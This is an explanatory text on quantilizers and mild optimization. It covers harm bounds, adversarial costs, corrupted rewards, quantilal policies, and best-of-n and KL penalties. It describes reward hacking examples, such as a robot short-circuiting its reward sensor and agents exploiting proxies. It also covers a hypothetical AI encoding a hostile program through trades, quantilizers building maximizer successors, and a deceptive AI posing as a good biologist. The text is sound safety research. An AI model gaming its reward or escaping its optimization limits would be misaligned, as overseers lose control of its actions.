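A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions to take. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring actions, with probabilities based on a base distribution, such as the actions human workers would take. A plan that almost no human worker would try therefore stays unlikely even if it scores highest.

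To build a q-quantilizer, designers need a base distribution, a proxy and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected proxy score. Starting from the top, it adds up their probabilities in the base distribution until the total reaches q, and it discards every action below that point. It then picks at random among the rest, in the same proportions as in the base distribution. The remaining probabilities add up to q, so dividing each of them by q makes them add up to 1. If B(a) is an action's probability in the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is

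$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} B(a)/q & \text{above the cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{below the cutoff} \end{cases}$$

When the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action keeps only the part above the cutoff. Definitions differ slightly on ties. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily, while Turner and Tadepalli divide the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The guarantee below holds either way.

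With q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing, so it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose only the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce. It then differs from a maximizer only in ignoring actions the base distribution never produces. A system can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution, scoring them, and picking one of the top 100 at random.

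In Gans's three-output example, the proxy ranks C first, then A, then B. A 0.5-quantilizer keeps all of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points. After dividing by 0.5, it answers C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, so its expected true value is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.880. The same calculation for other values of q gives:

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
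|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer does better than best-of-n did at its peak (0.844), because the cutoff removes B completely and only doubles the probability of C. But a quantilizer can still overoptimize. Below about q = 0.064, it does worse than the model's unselected answers, and at q = 0.02 it behaves exactly like a maximizer.

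### Why the expected harm is limited

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is some harm that the proxy leaves out. The cost can be zero or positive, and nobody needs to know which actions have it. The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times likelier than it was, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{B(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_B[c]$$

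A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. This bound is useful because it holds for every non-negative cost function.

A quantilizer's expected cost can be anywhere up to the guaranteed limit. In Gans's example, if each answer C has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.02 under the base distribution and 0.2 for a 0.1-quantilizer, exactly ten times as much. If the cost is instead the chance of an unacceptable answer, it falls from 0.257 to 0.2. The limit in that case is 2.57, which is higher than any probability can be.

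Wahi's example with the common worthless output showed that such a limit is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human work are an obvious source, but an AI that learns to imitate them will get some rare actions wrong, and dividing by q enlarges those mistakes too.

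The limit also helps with delegation, which was a serious problem for satisficers. MIRI argues that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. If people would hand the job to an unrestrained maximizer once in a million jobs, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000. The limit makes such delegation rare but gives the quantilizer no reason to avoid it. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer also has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

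### Why no other rule scores higher under the same cap

Of all the rules that keep every action's probability within 1/q times its base probability, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. Suppose a rule gives a high-scoring action less than its cap, B(a)/q, while giving some probability to a lower-scoring action. Moving a little probability from the lower-scoring action to the higher-scoring one raises the expected score without exceeding the cap. Such improvements stop being possible only when the top-scoring actions are at their caps and all lower-scoring actions have zero probability, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability.

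In Gans's example, best-of-2 nearly doubles the chance of C to 3.96%, almost as high as with a 0.5-quantilizer. But it still answers B 24% of the time, and its expected proxy score is 0.587, compared with the quantilizer's 0.621.

No rule that breaks the cap can guarantee the same limit on harm for every possible cost. Suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and that this action costs 1 while all others cost nothing. The rule's expected cost is then more than 1/q times that of the base distribution. Since no rule that obeys the cap scores higher than the quantilizer, no rule with the same guarantee does either.

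People often ask why a quantilizer doesn't drop the very top scorers, since those are the most suspicious. In Gans's example, dropping the top 2% and keeping the next 49% would leave only A, with a true value of 0.9. Contributors to the LessWrong thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* agree that this can work when most of the danger comes from options at, say, the 99.99th percentile, and options at the 99th are good enough. If designers knew the distributions of the true values and the errors, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, but small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer a lot. Without such knowledge, there is little reason to trim, because the remaining actions still become 1/q times as likely, so the guarantee is no stronger, and the expected proxy score is lower.

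### Costs placed by an adversary

The same result can be read as the solution to a game. The designer chooses a rule, knowing only that the average hidden cost in the base distribution is at most k. An adversary who knows the rule then assigns the cost to actions so that the outcome is as bad as the limit allows.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and k is 0.1. The adversary can then subtract a total of 100 points from the plans' true values. A maximizer takes the top plan, so the adversary subtracts all 100 points from that plan, leaving a true value of 10 − 100 = −90. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, which score 9.5 on average. If the adversary subtracts all 100 points from one of those plans, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of losing 100 points. If the adversary subtracts one point from each,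 the quantilizer always loses 1. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, so the quantilizer's expected true value is at least 8.5. Imitation, which picks at random from all 1,000 plans, guarantees an expected true value of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but the apple that a faulty standard ranks best may be the rotten one.

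In general, the quantilizer guarantees its expected proxy score minus k/q. No other rule with the same cap can guarantee more, because its expected proxy score is at most the quantilizer's and the adversary can still cause a loss of k/q by putting the whole cost on the action the rule amplifies most. A rule that ever takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action arbitrarily bad without affecting the average.

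The guarantee therefore depends on the randomness. Carey notes that many methods for combining imitation with optimization choose the single action with the best weighted sum of the two. In the example, such a method picks one plan, and the adversary puts all 100 points on it. With a million plans instead of a thousand, the loss would be 100,000. Preferring human-like actions isn't enough to limit the loss if the system always picks the same one.

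The guarantee is also easy to lose without noticing. In the example, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected proxy score from 9.5 to 9.95 but lowers the guaranteed true value from 8.5 to −0.05. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Choosing q sensibly requires an estimate of k, which designers may have no good way to make.

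### What if the proxy can also be too pessimistic?

The hidden effects so far have only been costs, but Carey considers hidden benefits too. The true reward is then the proxy plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. Carey's only assumption about the hidden part's average is that it is at least −k over the human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. Carey reasons that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations.

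If the hidden part can be extremely bad but never better than some limit c, a quantilizer still offers the best guarantee. For the proof, treat the shortfall from c as a cost. It is never negative, and its average in the base distribution is at most k + c, so under the quantilizer it is at most (k + c)/q. The expected true reward is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

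where g is the proxy score. The last term can be large. In the example with 1,000 plans, let c be 1. The adversary can add a hidden benefit of 1 to each of the 900 plans that the quantilizer discards, and this pays for another 900 points of cost on the 100 plans it keeps. The guaranteed value falls from 8.5 to −0.5. The best guarantee may then come from a q close to 1, or from 1 itself, which is plain imitation.

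Quantilizing doesn't give the best guarantee when losses have a limit and benefits don't. Suppose no plan can be more than 3 points worse than its score. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 7 points. A 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 6.5, because the adversary can take 3 points from each plan the quantilizer keeps and offset those losses in the average by adding points to the plans it discards. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more in this case than the better of maximization and imitation. In this example, imitation has the better guarantee once the possible loss exceeds 5.1 points.

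When the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some action more likely than it is under the base distribution, and another less likely. The adversary can put a cost on the first and a matching benefit on the second, so that the average over the base distribution doesn't change. The rule then gets more of the cost and less of the benefit, and the adversary can make this loss as large as it wants.

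| Hidden effects in the example | Guarantee for a maximizer | Guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer | Guarantee for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | −90 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Any cost, benefits up to 1 | −1,089 | −0.5 | 4.9 |
| Costs up to 3, any benefit | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Any cost, any benefit | none | none | 4.9 |

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose 1% of a worker's ordinary actions cause a disaster worth −1,000, another 1% prevent one, and the proxy doesn't measure either effect. The worker then does no net harm on average. But a 0.1-quantilizer could happen to keep all of the disastrous actions and none of the protective ones, which would make its expected loss 100.

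Which case applies probably depends on the job. A robot that paints a car can do far more unexpected harm than unexpected good, so it is close to the case where quantilizers do best. An AI that advises a government is probably closer to the last row of the table, because even routine advice can turn out enormously well or badly. If so, the guarantee is weakest for the systems whose mistakes would matter most. These are all worst-case results, though, and a rule without a guarantee can still do well if the errors don't fall where an adversary would put them.

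### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested this in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a system could exploit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
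| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The experimenter produced the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations, spending about four hours in total. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. The imitator was trained to copy all the demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations adds two sources of error that the theory leaves out, since the system has only a sample from the base distribution and the network copies that sample imperfectly.

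In all three tasks, the reinforcement learners got high proxy scores but low true rewards, and the quantilizers got higher true rewards. This happened even in Mountain Car and Hopper, where the hidden effects have no limit and the theoretical guarantee does not apply.

The results against imitation were much weaker. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better than the imitator. Larger values of q brought little improvement in Hopper, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. From the theory, one would expect quantilizers to do better in Video Pinball than in Hopper, because their guarantee holds only when hidden effects can never be positive, and Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where that is true.

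A plausible explanation for the Hopper result is that leaning forward went along with better performance in the human demonstrations, so the top 1% by the proxy were also better by the true reward. In Video Pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the network didn't learn to play better from the higher-scoring games. There may have been too few of them, since one percent of 380 demonstrations is only about four, compared with about 38 for 3,835. Because quantilizing didn't clearly raise the proxy score in Video Pinball, that experiment is weak evidence about what happens to the true reward when it does.

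Carey's abstract is more favorable than these results. It says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on the three tasks, but imitation was one of the baselines, and quantilization had only one clear win over it. That win used a value of q outside the range given in the description of the method, which is 0.125 to 0.5, although the plotted results also include 0.1 and 0.01. Since each setting had five training runs, the experiments are best taken as evidence that quantilizing can avoid some crude exploits, which imitation also avoids.

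### When a few rewards are wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a proxy that is accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper calls this a corrupt state.

Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. The reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes may be false, and the robot can't tell which from what it observes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least half of the states must be worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth 0.9 or more, and so on. Even then,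 an agent that maximizes the observed reward can miss out on nearly all the true reward it could have earned. The same can happen to an agent that knows about the corruption and maximizes its best estimate of the true reward, because it may also settle on a corrupt state.

Their quantilizing agent visits every state, keeps those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. This fixes the threshold instead of the fraction q, and the base distribution gives every state equal weight. (It is also a satisficer that chooses at random among its acceptable options.)

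Suppose that at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states pass, so at most about one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent therefore has at least a 96.8% chance of getting a true reward of at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94. An agent that knew where the corruption was could get at most 1, so quantilizing loses no more than about 0.06.

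Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer would choose. If they were scattered at random, a maximizer would rarely land on one, and randomness would achieve nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who supplies a slow one on purpose.

It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Suppose 99 of a robot's 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state. If the robot picks an action at random, it ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. If it picks one of the two states at random, it ends up there half the time. Common methods of adding randomness to reinforcement learning randomize over actions, so they give much less protection. This is the base distribution problem again, since the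 odds depend on whether the robot's options are described as actions or states.

Everitt and colleagues then ran a simple test on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and there were one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9. They compared their agent, at three thresholds, with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the average true reward from picking at random, with equal odds, among the good tiles and the corrupt one.

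| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing agent | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did far better with two or four good tiles, scoring about what an even choice would give. With one good tile it scored less than that, and at the highest threshold it barely beat Q-learning, so the agent as built apparently didn't choose evenly there. Individual runs also varied enormously, because each agent commits to a single tile. An average of 0.72 can mean that four runs in five get 0.9 and the fifth gets nothing. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out runs that get nothing.

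In most real tasks an agent can't earn rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. In one boat-racing game, a trained agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizing agent could give up a fifth of the observed reward and choose from a large range of policies that win.

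Sampling from the highest-scoring policies can fail when thousands of them collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general version of the quantilizer groups policies so that different groups get their reward from different states. They say it is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function, which allows an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

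## Does a quantilizer stay safe over many decisions?

A quantilizer raises the expected hidden harm of a single choice by a factor of at most 1/q, but most jobs involve many choices. Taylor used two simple games to show how much weaker this limit becomes when a quantilizer makes each choice separately. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution makes every number equally likely, and q is 12.5%, so the limit for one game is a factor of 8.

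If the quantilizer treats the two games as one choice, it ranks pairs of numbers by their total and picks one at random from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The hidden cost then rises at most eightfold. If it quantilizes each game separately, it always names two numbers of at least 0.875. Only 1 in 64 pairs from the base distribution has two numbers that high, so if all the hidden cost comes from those pairs, the cost becomes 64 times as large.

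For T separate choices, the factor can reach

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

With q = 12.5% and ten choices, this is 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The table extends Taylor's example to more games. Without any selection, the average score per game would be 0.50.

| Games | Limit on cost, chosen together | Average score per game | Limit on cost, chosen separately | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
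| 1 | 8 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.83 | 64 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.65 | 1.07 billion | 0.94 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.55 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 0.94 |

Choosing separately gets much better scores because it applies much more optimization pressure. A designer could keep the total factor at 8 by being less selective in each game, but that would mean keeping the top 81% of numbers in each of ten games, or the top 98% in each of a hundred, which is close to imitation.

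The other way to keep the limit is to quantilize over whole policies. Carey did this by ranking entire episodes of play, but the trained network still chose one move at a time, so it could combine moves from different people into a sequence that nobody had played. Everitt and colleagues designed an agent that quantilizes only once, when it chooses a state to stay in. Most tasks have too many policies to rank. A robot with two options in each of 20 situations already has more than a million policies.

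### What if the costs add up?

Separate choices are much safer if the hidden cost of a sequence is just the sum of the costs of its actions. Expected values add, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t c(a_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_Q[c(a_t)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_B[c(a_t)]$$

and the factor stays at 1/q however many choices there are. If a human worker spills paint on 1% of cars, a robot that quantilizes each job at 12.5% will spill it on at most 8%, whether it paints ten cars or ten million.

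Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous. In her counterexample, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the recorded bits as a program. If the bits encode a hostile AI, the computer starts it.

Each trade in that sequence had a 50% chance under the base distribution, so an AI that makes it with certainty only doubles its probability. If the harms of individual trades add up, the AI does at most twice the harm of random trading. That limit can fail if the harm depends on the whole sequence, because random trading would produce a given sequence of a million trades only once in 2^1,000,000 attempts on average.

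Taylor's point was that the assumption doesn't rule out such a sequence, though she didn't expect separate quantilizing to produce one. Her expectation seems right if each trade's score is its own profit, since the most profitable trades are very unlikely to spell out a program. It is less certain if each trade's score includes all the profit expected afterward and the hostile program would increase that profit. With two equally likely options at each step, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the one with the higher score, so over the whole sequence it would behave exactly like a maximizer.

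The example shows that actions that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in combination. This can happen with ordinary decisions too. Suppose doctors prescribe each of two drugs to 10% of patients, independently, so 1% get both. A system that quantilizes the two decisions separately at q = 0.1 could prescribe both drugs to every patient. Each drug would be prescribed ten times as often as before, but the combination would be prescribed a hundred times as often, and the combination might be the only thing that harms patients.

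### Putting the cost on situations

Taylor left open whether some assumption could allow separate choices while ruling out the trading disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment theorist, developed a partial answer using a Markov decision process, a standard model of tasks with many steps. The system is always in one of a finite number of states, and its action sets the odds of the next state. Each state has a known reward, and Kosoy adds an unknown penalty that is never negative. Rewards and penalties both add up over time, with the same discount for later steps. A reference policy, such as the way a human does the job, replaces the base distribution, and the designer assumes that this policy's average penalty is at most η.

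Under these assumptions, the only thing that matters about a policy is how much of its time it spends in each state. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, calls a similar quantity the occupancy measure, though its version also records the action taken. If a policy π spends a share Z_π(s) of its time in state s, and the reference policy σ spends Z_σ(s), then the average reward minus penalty that π can guarantee is

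$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

The second term is the largest loss an adversary can cause by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy is the one with the highest guarantee.

For example, suppose η is 0.1 and a worker spends 89% of the time painting by hand, 10% using a spray gun and 1% using an experimental machine, which earn rewards of 1, 2 and 5 an hour respectively. A maximizer always uses the machine, 100 times as often as the worker, so it guarantees only 5 − 100 × 0.1 = −5. Imitating the worker guarantees 1.14 − 0.1 = 1.04. The best policy uses the spray gun 91% of the time and the machine 9%, each about nine times as often as the worker, and guarantees about 1.36.

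A quantilizer with q = 0.11 would divide its time in the same way, because this robot can switch freely between methods. In most tasks, a system has to pass through some states to reach others, which makes many divisions of its time impossible. In those tasks, the quantilal policy is not a random pick from a top fraction of anything.

If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy is still fairly simple and depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize its choices. Even over long tasks, its guarantee is never lower than the reference policy's average reward minus η. If the reference policy also depends only on the current state, the guarantee approaches a fixed value as the distant future gets more weight.

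Computing the policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Kosoy's first algorithm finds the best possible guarantee by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. It then goes through the actions in each state one at a time, raising each action's minimum probability as far as it can without lowering the guarantee. This gives an approximate policy in polynomial time. Kosoy later showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) that an exact policy can also be computed in polynomial time.

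Whether this prevents the trading disaster depends on what counts as a state. If the states describe only the stock market, no penalty can apply to a pattern of trades. If they include the contents of the other computer's file, the hostile program is part of a state that random trading almost never reaches, so the policy incurs a large penalty for reaching it. But the algorithms' running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a record of just 30 trades has more than a billion possible values, so designers would have to know in advance which parts of the history matter. The algorithms also require knowledge of how the environment works, which a system learning on the job lacks.

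Some practical reinforcement learning methods are closely related to this approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against an adversary that chooses the reward. It reports better worst-case performance than ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes a policy for departing from a reference policy's occupancy measure.

ORPO-style penalties may also prevent real improvements over the safe policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploits the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength would make the policy trained on the true reward score best. For example, suppose a real improvement gains 2 points on the proxy at a distance of 4 from the safe policy, and an exploit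 gains 6 points at a distance of 8. The improvement scores higher than the safe policy only if the penalty is below 0.5 per unit of distance, but it scores higher than the exploit only if the penalty is above 1. These are toy environments, and Kosoy's guarantee would still hold in them, but it is of little use if the only way to get it is to stay with the safe policy.

### Can anyone supply a good base distribution?

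All of these limits are relative to the base distribution, so they guarantee little if ordinary actions already have large hidden effects. Taylor worried about such "butterfly effects". For example, leaving home a minute later changes who is on the road, which might cause one accident and prevent another. For a person who can't foresee these effects, the good and bad roughly cancel. But the quantilizer's limit is a multiple of the harm alone, which is already large before the good effects are subtracted.

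A superintelligent AI might be able to predict which actions have the bad effects. In the earlier example of a worker whose ordinary actions cause as many disasters as they prevent, selection could then upset the balance, but only if the harmful actions score better on the proxy.

Learning the base distribution from people creates a different problem. A very accurate model might predict that a worker will almost certainly pick up the spray gun, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more variety, but only because it makes mistakes. One suggestion is to ask what the person would have done under slightly different conditions, such as a different order of options or a warmer room. This gives a real spread of human choices, but some of them will be worse. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket outside might choose badly because the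 room is warm.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to do the task. The model might instead write as someone who merely believes they are good. Asking it to write as an extremely capable person produces better but riskier plans, such as a biologist's invention that makes engineered pandemics easier. If the system draws many samples and keeps the best, it becomes more likely to select text written as a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. A commenter replies that the fair comparison is with systems that aren't based on human behavior, and considers unsafe training data a bigger problem than filtering the samples.

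Another commenter suggests training a model on its own outputs, so that the work it ordinarily produces gradually improves. If each round trained the model only on the top tenth of its outputs, an output could become up to ten times as likely each round, and these limits would multiply as they do for separate choices. After six rounds, some outputs could be a million times as likely as in the original model.

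Yudkowsky raised the opposite problem, that good long-run outcomes may be very rare in the base distribution. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a worker does each one well half the time. The worker then gets all 20 right about once in a million projects, and a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among whole projects succeeds at most once in 10,000. If the proxy favors the right choice at every step, a 0.5-quantilizer applied to each step separately succeeds every time. The compounding that weakens the guarantee therefore also makes a quantilizer good at long projects. Designers can sometimes make success more common. If an AI has to make a paperclip, they could provide steel wire and a tool for bending it, so that many ordinary plans work.

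### Would a quantilizer keep quantilizing?

Yudkowsky and *Embedded Agency* appear to disagree about whether a quantilizer would stay a quantilizer. On Arbital, Yudkowsky writes that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, "isn't just as happy" to rewrite itself into a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer. *Embedded Agency* doubts that quantilizers "tile", or build successors that decide the same way, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its decision rule.

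The two claims are about somewhat different kinds of quantilizer. Yudkowsky describes one that works on outcomes. It considers what could happen if it did nothing, and tries to narrow those possibilities only to, say, the best 1%. A maximizer would narrow them much further, so building one would exceed that limit even if it took almost no effort. This assumes that the AI can predict what the maximizer would do and counts the results as its own. *Embedded Agency* describes a quantilizer that picks actions from a trusted base distribution. Becoming a maximizer is just another action, and it may well have a high expected score. The quantilizer avoids it only to the extent that it is rare in the base distribution.

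Both claims can therefore be true. A quantilizer over actions is less likely than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer if the people in the base distribution almost never take actions that would create one. But the risk still builds up over many decisions, as it does for a satisficer. If the chance per decision is one in a million in the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it to one in 10,000, and after 10,000 decisions the chance that it has become a maximizer could be as high as 63%. The protection is weaker if the base distribution comes from AI engineers, who build optimizers as part of their normal work.

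Yudkowsky says only that quantilizing might be incremental progress toward reflective stability. Theory does little to settle whether it is. According to *Embedded Agency*, as of 2019 the formal results on when an agent can trust its future self covered only limited decision rules, such as satisficing.

A quantilizer could lose its guarantee even if its successors followed the same rule. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer builds another that uses the first one's behavior as its base distribution. Some actions could then be 100 times as likely as they were among the original humans, and 1,000 times as likely if the second builds a third. To keep the original tenfold limit, each successor would have to inherit the human base distribution as well as the rule, and account for the selection its predecessors had already made.

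## Do best-of-n and KL penalties make language models mild optimizers?

Two common ways of improving a language model's answers also limit how far the answers move from a base distribution. Best-of-n limits this through the number of draws, and reinforcement learning often does so with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Best-of-n gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, while a KL penalty gives a much weaker one.

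### The cap on best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an output only if the model draws it. If B(a) is the chance of drawing output a in one attempt, then

$$P(a) \;\le\; 1-(1-B(a))^n \;\le\; n\,B(a)$$

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so its limit on expected hidden harm also applies to best-of-n, however wrong the reward model's scores are.

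Under the same cap, the quantilizer earns at least as high an expected proxy score as best-of-n. Let u be an output's percentile by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at u by $n\,u^{n-1}$ (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). This factor reaches n only at u = 1, whereas the quantilizer multiplies the density by n throughout the top 1/n of outputs and by zero everywhere else.

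With n = 10, the quantilizer's answer is at the 95th percentile on average, and best-of-n's is at the 91st. In 35% of cases, none of the ten draws lands in the top tenth, so best-of-n returns something worse. But best-of-n is more convenient because it needs only ten draws, while a quantilizer needs enough to estimate where the top tenth begins.

The cap applies to a single selection, so it multiplies over many steps, as a quantilizer's does. It is also relative to the model that writes the drafts, so it offers little protection if earlier training has already made bad outputs common. When n is in the thousands, the cap allows even rare flaws to become common.

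The same reasoning limits the reward model's error on the answers that best-of-n picks. Suppose its average squared error is ε² on the base distribution. Because no output becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error after selection is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n·ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws it is 1, which is already the largest error possible.

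Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss does grow at about this rate in some cases. They also show that, in the worst case, the loss from best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model's error ε a thousand times smaller would then reduce the loss a hundredfold with best-of-n and a thousandfold with the best possible method.

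### What a KL penalty asks for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to score well with a reward model and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If g(x) is the reward for output x, the aim is to find the distribution P that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,B)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

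$$P^*(x) = \frac{B(x)\,e^{g(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential reweighting of earlier sections, with k = 1/β. To check it, replace log B(x) in the first expression with log P\*(x) − g(x)/β + log Z. The rewards cancel, and what remains is β log Z − β D(P‖P\*), where D is the KL divergence. Since KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, P\* is the best choice.

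A model that reached this solution would still sample its answers and would keep some of the variety it had before training. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) interprets the solution as a Bayesian update, in which the base distribution is the prior and the reward is evidence about which answers people prefer. The solution is mild in the sense that it doesn't put all its probability on the top-scoring output unless β is close to zero.

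Each increase in n moves best-of-n's answers further from the base model, so the method has no fixed target. Faria and Smith estimate that when rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-n roughly matches the KL solution for a penalty weight β that depends on n. Their formula gives β as about 0.42σ for 100 draws and 0.21σ for a million.

Their own method, QAlign, keeps β fixed and uses extra computation to approximate P\* more closely. It starts with one answer, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with probability

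$$\min\!\left(1,\; e^{(g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}})/\beta}\;\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

where L is the length of each version. Over many rounds, the answers come to follow P\*. For problems with a definite answer, the system then takes a majority vote among them. Faria and Smith report better results than best-of-n or ordinary majority voting on tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, with no decline as they added computation. But a fixed target is only as good as the reward and the β that define it. With a bad reward and a small β, QAlign would settle reliably on bad answers.

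### Why a KL limit is weaker than a probability cap

An earlier example showed that KL barely registers an action that goes from one in a million to 1%. Making the action a thousand times rarer hardly helps. Suppose a system takes an action 1% of the time that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\log 0.99 \;\approx\; 0.161 - 0.010 \;=\; 0.151 \text{ nats}$$

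The system in this example has made one action ten million times as likely, while best-of-2, which has a slightly larger KL divergence (about 0.19 nats), can at most double the probability of any output.

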